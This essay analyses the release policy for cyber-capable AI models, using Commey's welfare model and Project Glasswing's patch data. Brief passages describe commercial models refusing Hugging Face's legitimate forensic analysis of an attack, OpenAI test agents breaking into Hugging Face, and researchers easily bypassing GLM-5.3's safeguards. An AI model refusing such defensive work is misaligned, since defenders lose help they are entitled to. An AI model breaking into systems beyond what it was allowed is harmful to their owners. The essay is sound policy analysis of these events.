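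Computing power is a scarce input for AI, as uranium was for atomic bombs in the 1940s. The United States has most of it, but its hold is less complete than the one Groves claimed over uranium. Advanced chips are harder to obtain than ore in one respect, because a country cannot find them by prospecting. CIA analysts estimated what a rival could do from the known supply of one scarce input and discounted direct evidence that the rival was doing more. An analyst could still make the same mistake by judging Chinese models only by China's share of chips, even though anyone can test the published models.

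Fuchs's description of the bomb was useful only to a country that could also build reactors, whereas EternalBlue was ready to run. Stolen model weights are closer to EternalBlue, although the thief still needs many specialised chips. How easily a secret can be stolen depends on its size and on how many people are trusted with it. Somebody could have explained differential cryptanalysis in an afternoon, yet it apparently never leaked from the small group who knew it. A company that serves millions of customers has to run its weights on many computers and trust many more people than that group did.

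**Defences.** Nobody could protect a city from an atomic bomb. IBM built its defence into DES before anyone used the cipher, so every user had it. Thousands of organisations had to install the patch for EternalBlue themselves, and many had not done so two months later. Most repairs prompted by AI models have been slow in the same way. Software makers have yet to fix most of the flaws that Anthropic reported, and users then have to install each fix. Software makers can get closer to IBM's result by checking new programs with the best models before releasing them.

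### Costly to train, cheap to copy and on sale

An AI model is expensive to develop but easy to copy, and none of the older secrets was both to the same degree. Each new atomic bomb needed its own plutonium, so a country that stole the design still had to pay for almost everything else. EternalBlue was easy to copy, but developing an exploit had never cost as much as training a frontier model. High costs can keep most countries from training a model, but those countries avoid most of the expense if they steal or download the weights.

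No one sold the older secrets to the public. The NSA had no EternalBlue customers to complain if it withdrew the tool, and Groves did not have to recover the cost of the bomb. But AI companies need sales to pay for their next models. Selling access lets rivals test a model and perhaps learn from its answers, and the prospect of sales gives them a reason to build their own. A state that wants to keep a commercial model secret must replace the income from sales or go without it.

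The older secrets also stayed much the same while their holders kept them. In 1990, academics published the same attack on ciphers that IBM had known in 1974, so the date they caught up is clear. But a developer that matches Mythos Preview today has matched a model that its maker has since replaced several times. The five months in the table therefore measure how long one level of skill stayed scarce, and do not show that the leading company lost its lead.

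A model that a state never announced would have an advantage over Mythos Preview, because rivals would not know what the secret model could do. Academic cryptographers were similarly unaware of the attack IBM had found, but they were few and had no commercial reason to look for it. AI companies, by contrast, would keep making their models better at programming, and therefore at hacking, whether or not they suspected that a secret model existed.

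## What a delay is worth and whom it delays

Restricting Mythos Preview kept its exploit-building skill scarce for about five months. The protection from such a delay depends on who has to wait. Delaying criminals helps, but people stay exposed if the programmers who would have repaired their software also have to wait. Such a restriction may hardly delay a hostile state.

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) supposes that a laboratory has trained a model useful for both attack and defence, and calculates which way of releasing it would leave society best off.

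### Three groups and four policies

Commey divides the model's potential users into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and rich criminal groups, can look for a substitute if they cannot get the model. Opportunists have few resources and use whatever is easy to obtain, so their number grows as access gets easier. Distributed defenders are the many independent maintainers and organisations that could use the model to protect software.

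The laboratory has four choices. It can keep the model behind a controlled service. It can publish the weights after giving selected defenders a head start, called the defender-first window. Or it can publish the weights at once, with either default safeguards or almost none.

In Commey's model, each group under restriction finds an adequate substitute at a random time. If the average rate is λ finds per year, the average wait is 1/λ years. The baseline rate is 0.95 for adversaries (λ_S), an average wait of 1.05 years, and 0.70 for defenders (λ_D), an average wait of 1.43 years. Commey chose these figures for illustration and did not estimate them from data. When a group tries several routes to a substitute, their rates add up. For example, if theft and independent development would each take an adversary two years on average, trying both would reduce the average wait to one year.

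### Why restriction can favour adversaries

Count each year with the capability as worth 1, and discount later years at a rate ρ. Somebody who finds a substitute at time T and keeps it for good has a total of e^(−ρT)/ρ. The probability density of finding it at time T is λe^(−λT), so the average total is

A = (1/ρ) × ∫ λe^(−λT) × e^(−ρT) dT = λ ÷ [ρ(λ + ρ)]

with the integral running from zero to infinity. This always rises with λ. Restriction therefore gives adversaries more discounted time with the capability than defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. At Commey's discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years and defenders 1.90. Immediate release would give both groups 2.86.

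The result is close to common sense, because the group that finds substitutes faster waits less. It does not make release the better choice, because release would remove the adversaries' advantage but also give them the capability sooner and make it available to the opportunists.

### What release adds after a year

If a group finds a substitute at a rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λt). Release gives everyone the capability, so this is also the share of the capability that release adds for that group. After one year, the share is e^(−0.95), or about 0.39, for adversaries and e^(−0.70), or about 0.50, for defenders. It is nearly 1 for opportunists, who have almost no way to find a substitute.

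Whether that is a good exchange depends on what each group does with the capability. Suppose each unit prevents as much harm when defenders use it as it causes when sophisticated adversaries do. Defenders then gain 0.11 more than those adversaries, and release is worthwhile only if opportunists do less than about 11 per cent as much harm per unit as the sophisticated adversaries. Commey also subtracts a penalty because nobody can recall published weights, and this would lower the 11 per cent limit.

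Which of the two larger groups gains more from release can also change. If defenders found substitutes at a rate of 1.5 and adversaries at a rate of 0.2, release would add 0.22 for defenders and 0.82 for adversaries. Release could still add more for adversaries if they found substitutes faster than defenders, provided the model was several times more useful for attack than for defence.

### When release beats control

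Withholding a model achieves less if adversaries would soon have had a substitute anyway. In a simple version of the calculation, where harm rises in proportion to capability, the case for release over controlled access improves steadily as λ_S goes up. The balance tips at

λ_S* = ρθ ÷ (1 − θ)

where θ compares two amounts. The first is what release would cost society, after subtracting all its benefits, if adversaries could never find a substitute. The second is the harm adversaries would do if they had the capability from the start. If θ is 0.6, a figure chosen only for illustration, the tipping point is a rate of 0.525, and release is better whenever adversaries would need less than about 1.9 years on average. If they needed only five months, control would be better only with θ above 0.87.

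There may be no tipping point. If opportunists do enough damage, θ is above 1 and control is better however fast adversaries catch up. If release has very large benefits for everyone else, θ is below 0 and control is never better.

In the full comparison, Commey assumes that harm rises disproportionately as the gap between attackers and defenders widens. He calculates welfare under each policy at the baseline, then repeats the comparison for 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen inputs.

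| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window, then weights with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Weights with safeguards at once | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Weights with minimal restrictions at once | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access is best in 7.7 per cent of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3 per cent with wider ones. The best window at the baseline lasts 1.72 years, but Commey allowed no window longer than two years and warns against treating the length as a recommendation.

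In this calculation, the case for control depends more on how much harm ordinary criminals do than on how soon a rival state catches up, which is what governments mostly argue about. Controlled access is best in 2.5 per cent of combinations when these opportunists do the least harm and 38.2 per cent when they do the most. It is best in 25.3 per cent when adversaries are slowest to find substitutes and 12.9 per cent when they are fastest.

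The evidence on ordinary criminals is thin. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* reports that in May 2026 Google confirmed the first known case of an attacker using a zero-day that an AI system had found and turned into an exploit. The attacker was a criminal, and the flaw let him get around two-factor authentication. This shows that some criminals can already use AI this way without Mythos, but we can't tell from one case how many more would if the best models were freely available.

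Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can always remove default safeguards, so the purpose of these safeguards is to deter opportunists. In his baseline, they deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse and reduce the benefit to defenders by 13 per cent. The 62 per cent figure seems high for hacking, given how easily Anthropic's researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards, although a careless criminal might not bother to try.

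### The race inside a defender-first window

A head start protects people only if the selected defenders get their repairs in place before rivals have a substitute and before the public release. Let μ be the rate at which they finish, so that repairs take 1/μ years on average, and let τ be the length of the window. The defenders finish at time *t* with density μe^(−μt), and the chance that rivals still have nothing by then is e^(−λ_S t). Multiplying these and adding up over the whole window gives the chance of success:

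μ ÷ (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

The first part is the chance that defenders beat rivals in a race with no time limit, and the second allows for the window's end. If rivals need six months on average, λ_S is 2, and the formula gives these chances:

| Average time to complete repairs | Three-month window | Six-month window | Window with no end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
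| Three months | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Six months | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| One year | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

Faster repairs help much more than a longer window. If defenders need a year to make repairs, extending a six-month window indefinitely raises their chance of success from 26 to 33 per cent. Cutting the repair time to three months instead raises it to 63 per cent. The odds are worse in Commey's own example, where repairs take two years and rivals need three months. Defenders then succeed 11 per cent of the time with a one-year window, and a longer one would hardly help.

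### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the aim of Project Glasswing as giving defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. Anthropic did not plan to publish the weights afterwards, so this defender-first window would end when somebody else's model caught up.

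Project Glasswing began on 7 April 2026 with about 50 partners. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more on 2 June, in more than 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and health care. Each had to meet security requirements first. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

By 22 May the partners and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which handles much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs and considered 400 of them serious. Outsiders cannot count how many of these the partners have fixed, because companies often repair their own products without announcing it.

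Outsiders can follow only the separate search of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the first public figures for reports and patches, which Anthropic (2026) has since updated.

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
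| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |

By November, outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the suspected flaws and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2 per cent. But the confirmed flaws include some that others had already reported and some that maintainers do not intend to fix, and nobody had independently checked the other five-sixths of the findings.

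VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts far fewer fixes, 217, with only 15 added since September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) found that the totals differ because VulnCheck counted the findings that Anthropic's public ledger labels as fixed, whereas the 629 includes every reported flaw for which the maintainer has released a patch. The claim that repairs had stalled depends on the same label. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) put Anthropic's wider count at 421 in early September, so maintainers patched about 200 more flaws over the next two months. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the model, so neither is a neutral source.

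Even by Anthropic's count, maintainers patch only about 100 flaws a month. At that rate they would need more than three years to work through the remaining reports, though some of those describe duplicates or harmless bugs. The window was much shorter, ending in late August with the release of GLM-5.3's weights. By then maintainers had patched roughly 400 of the flaws.

### How long repairs take

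Anthropic reported in May that serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only bugs that had a patch, and by then maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious ones Anthropic had reported. The quickest repairs come first, so this early average is too low and makes the race to patch look closer to won than it is.

Organisations also have to install a patch once it is released. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to be using, which organisations have most reason to fix quickly. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports that at 1,293 firms, between 86 and 97 per cent of the serious flaws still open were more than three months old. This is weaker evidence that patching is slow, because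 a count of open flaws excludes those already patched.

Attackers are much quicker. The security company Rapid7 found that in the third quarter of 2026 they exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). AI appeared in only 8 per cent of the incidents Rapid7 tracked, so most attackers were this fast without visible help from it.

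These figures give a rough estimate of the chance of winning Commey's race. Suppose that writing a patch takes a median of 100 days, near the bottom of the range Lbath and colleagues found for ordinary reports, and that installing it takes a median of 87 more days. With a six-month window and rivals who need six months on average, the chance that a given organisation is protected in time is about 0.23. This is lower than the chance with a single repair that takes six months, partly because writing and installing a patch are rarely both quick.

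*What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) found that attackers concentrate on a small part of all published flaws, so a programme that repaired the right few hundred could prevent most of the damage even with a very low fix rate. VulnCheck has traced only two known cases of exploitation among 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. Most of these flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or maintainers may have fixed the useful ones in time. The count leaves out any use by spies that went unnoticed.

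### The people who write the patches

Many open-source programs depend on a few volunteers. When someone reports a flaw, a maintainer has to reproduce it, decide whether an attacker could reach it, write a fix that does not break anything else and release a new version. Anthropic acknowledges that several maintainers were badly short of capacity by May, and that some asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design patches.

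False alarms make this worse. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a program that much other software uses to transfer data. In May he spent hours on five "confirmed" findings from Mythos Preview and was left with one flaw of low severity. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes a later batch of 45 reports. Of the 34 that Stenberg had gone through, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Curl is unusually well-examined code, so other projects may get better results. But Garrity also found that, among flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent.

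KIberblick writes that since 26 October curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because of the "avalanche" of reports from all sources. That saves Stenberg work, but anyone can read about such a flaw before a patch exists. If he or the person reporting the flaw underestimates its severity, attackers learn of a serious flaw at the same time as he does.

Anthropic also has too few people to review what its models find. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that by October Anthropic's models had found more than 29,000 suspected flaws, of which the company had reviewed about 6,000. It responded with OSS Scanner, which sends findings that no person has checked straight to projects that sign up. Maintainers get the reports sooner but have to check them themselves. The lack of prior review may partly explain why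 maintainers have patched a much smaller share of the reports Anthropic sent directly, although those reports are probably also newer and less serious on average.

Delay has a downside even while a finding stays secret, because others may find the same flaw. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had already fixed before Anthropic reported them. By November, Anthropic had marked about 1,650 entries in its ledger as duplicates. VulnCheck takes these as a sign that other people keep finding the same flaws, though some may be flaws that Anthropic recorded twice. If VulnCheck is right about most of them, a state with a secret stock of flaws should expect to lose it quickly.

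Companies with paid engineers patch flaws much faster than open-source maintainers do. In three weeks, business customers of Anthropic's scanning product patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own code using Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale. By about the same date, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The companies had a weaker model, but they employed people to fix the code and did not need to coordinate with a stranger. So for many defenders, engineers' time is scarcer than access to the best model.

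Funding could pay for some of that time. Anthropic has given $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised another $35 million in Claude credits. Credits can pay for a model to draft patches, but a maintainer still has to read them. OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) argues that shared software needs sustained investment, not just emergency fixes. That is hard to dispute, given that PHP's developers had known about one flaw for two years.

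### Defenders left outside

Anthropic wrote in June that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members, at most one for every thousand on that estimate.

Small organisations have the least chance of joining, but many would gain little from the model. A village clinic cannot repair the software it uses. It needs its supplier to fix the product and somebody to install the update. Choosing large suppliers as partners is therefore a sensible way to protect small users, provided that the updates reach them. It does not help a clinic that depends on a small supplier outside the partnership.

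Open-source maintainers can apply for OSS Scanner, but Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) limits it to established projects that are critical to infrastructure or users' security. Brand-new projects typically do not qualify. Anthropic also says the service is meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This is reasonable, since more unchecked reports would only overwhelm an exhausted volunteer, but it leaves the weakest projects with the slower service.

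Poorer states face a similar problem. The partners in June came from more than 15 countries. But most countries have fewer than 100 million inhabitants, so a national power company in one of them could hardly match the scale of harm by which Anthropic judged its partners. Poorer states' governments do benefit from repairs to Windows or Linux, but those repairs don't fix the tax or hospital records software that a local firm wrote for them, and few people outside the country have reason to examine that code.

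Open weights alone would not solve this. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, so few hospitals can use the model even though anyone may download it. A poor country could rent the chips, or several countries could share them. Either would be cheaper than training a model, but the countries would also need engineers who know the local software.

Closed models can refuse to help even a well-equipped defender in an emergency. When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff needed AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. They finished the job with GLM-5.2, an open model, on their own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company. Hugging Face did not name the companies whose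 models refused, and a single case cannot show how often such refusals happen. But it shows why a defender might want an open model in reserve even when closed ones are better.

In August Anthropic began to offer the results of Mythos 5 more widely without offering the model itself. Business customers can have the model scan their own code and get a list of flaws with suggested patches, and security companies can build the same scanning into their products. Customers cannot ask for an exploit, which makes this compromise much better than having to choose between full access and none. But the service reaches only those who pay or whose supplier does, and foreign customers still depend on American permission, as allies learned in June.

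### More information or more access

In their April essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie argued that fifty companies, however well chosen, could not replace the knowledge of the whole research community. A specialist in medical devices or factory controllers might find flaws that Anthropic's engineers would not know to look for. Schneier and Lie wanted funded access for academic and civil-society researchers, independent audits, and a duty to publish overall performance figures, but they did not ask Anthropic to make the model widely available. They objected more fundamentally to a private company deciding alone which parts of the world's infrastructure to protect first.

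Anthropic has answered calls for wider access by saying that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. In May it warned that if somebody released a similar model without such safeguards, almost anyone in the world could soon exploit flawed software cheaply. Commey's figures give that reply some support, since in them release gives opportunists nearly the full capability but defenders only half of it after a year.

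But the reply does not address most of what Schneier and Lie asked for. A criminal gains nothing from learning the model's rate of false alarms, and an auditor can examine how Anthropic chose its partners without publishing any flaws. Only giving researchers access carries a real risk, because each new group of users adds accounts that could leak. Anthropic could reduce that risk by giving specialists results without direct access to the model, as it now does for business customers.

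Anthropic has met part of the demand by publishing its dashboard since May, with counts that outsiders such as Garrity can criticise. This did not satisfy Schneier, who complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, on Schneier on Security, that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic cannot publish details of unfixed flaws without endangering users, but it could let an independent body check the raw findings, including the rejected ones. Such an audit would settle much of the argument between Anthropic and VulnCheck.

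### Where the calculation is weakest

Commey assumes that the rate at which each group finds a substitute never changes, so a rival still without one is as likely to find it in the twenty-sixth week as in the first. Training a model takes months, which makes very early success unlikely unless the rival steals one. If rivals needed exactly six months instead of six on average, defenders who take three months on average would have a 0.86 chance of succeeding within a six-month window, instead of 0.63. Defenders who take a year on average would have a 0.39 chance instead of 0.26. The constant rate therefore understates the defenders' chances against a rival that trains its own model, but it may be about right for one that steals a model.

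Commey also assumes that the groups find substitutes independently. That assumption failed with the release of GLM-5.3, which adversaries and defenders could download on the same day. When the substitute is an open model, adversaries have an advantage only if they got something earlier by another route or can put the model to use faster. Commey tested the second possibility at his baseline and found that immediate release with safeguards beat the defender-first window only when defenders turned the published model into working protection sooner than adversaries turned it into attacks.

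The calculation treats access as all or nothing and uses a single λ for "hacking", so it misses differences in what each model can do. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits but stayed well behind it in complete operations, and defenders could find many flaws with ordinary public models long before they had access to either.

The formula for the window describes one representative repair. If a chance of 0.63 holds for every organisation, about 37 in 100 are still exposed when the race ends. That is enough for an attacker who does not care which one he gets into, so 0.63 is not the chance that the whole country is safe. The formula also leaves out leaks, and open-source repairs leak because the work happens in public. GLM-5.3's success with Firefox's published fixes supports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument, reported in InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security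 Disclosure* (2026), that keeping a flaw quiet until the patch is ready protects people less than it used to.

As Commey acknowledges, nobody has measured the quantities that would decide the matter, including how long a state needs to get a substitute and how many criminals a free model would equip. His calculation is useful for finding which assumption an argument for secrecy or openness depends on, but it is a poor way to choose a release date.

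### A state that hoards the flaws

If a state uses its model to collect flaws for attack, it tells nobody about them, so the repair rate μ is zero. The chance of a successful window is then also zero, however long the state keeps the model secret. The only exceptions are the ministries that the state quietly protects.

Hoarding the model keeps it from opportunists until another developer publishes a similar one, but the old flaws will still be unpatched when that happens. Glasswing has produced only a few hundred open-source patches from 38,000 suspected flaws, but a state that hoarded the same flaws would have produced none.

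The same model can serve both purposes. The Next Web, repeating a report by TechTimes, writes that about six Anthropic engineers work inside the NSA to adapt Mythos for operations, which unnamed sources said could include attacks on networks in China and Iran. Nobody has publicly confirmed this third-hand account. If it is true, Anthropic's model is finding flaws for maintainers to repair while an intelligence agency may be using it to find others that the agency wants left unrepaired.

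Withholding a model also makes less sense against a state that already has an equivalent, because that state's capability is the same whether or not the laboratory releases its model. In this case, according to Commey, release is better if the yearly gain in defence and other benefits, minus the extra harm by opportunists, exceeds the yearly equivalent of the one-time loss from giving up control of the weights. Once Chinese intelligence has an equivalent, keeping an American model from it therefore protects nobody. The remaining reason to restrict the model would be to keep it from criminals, and a service that checks who its customers are can exclude most of them without excluding a Danish hospital.
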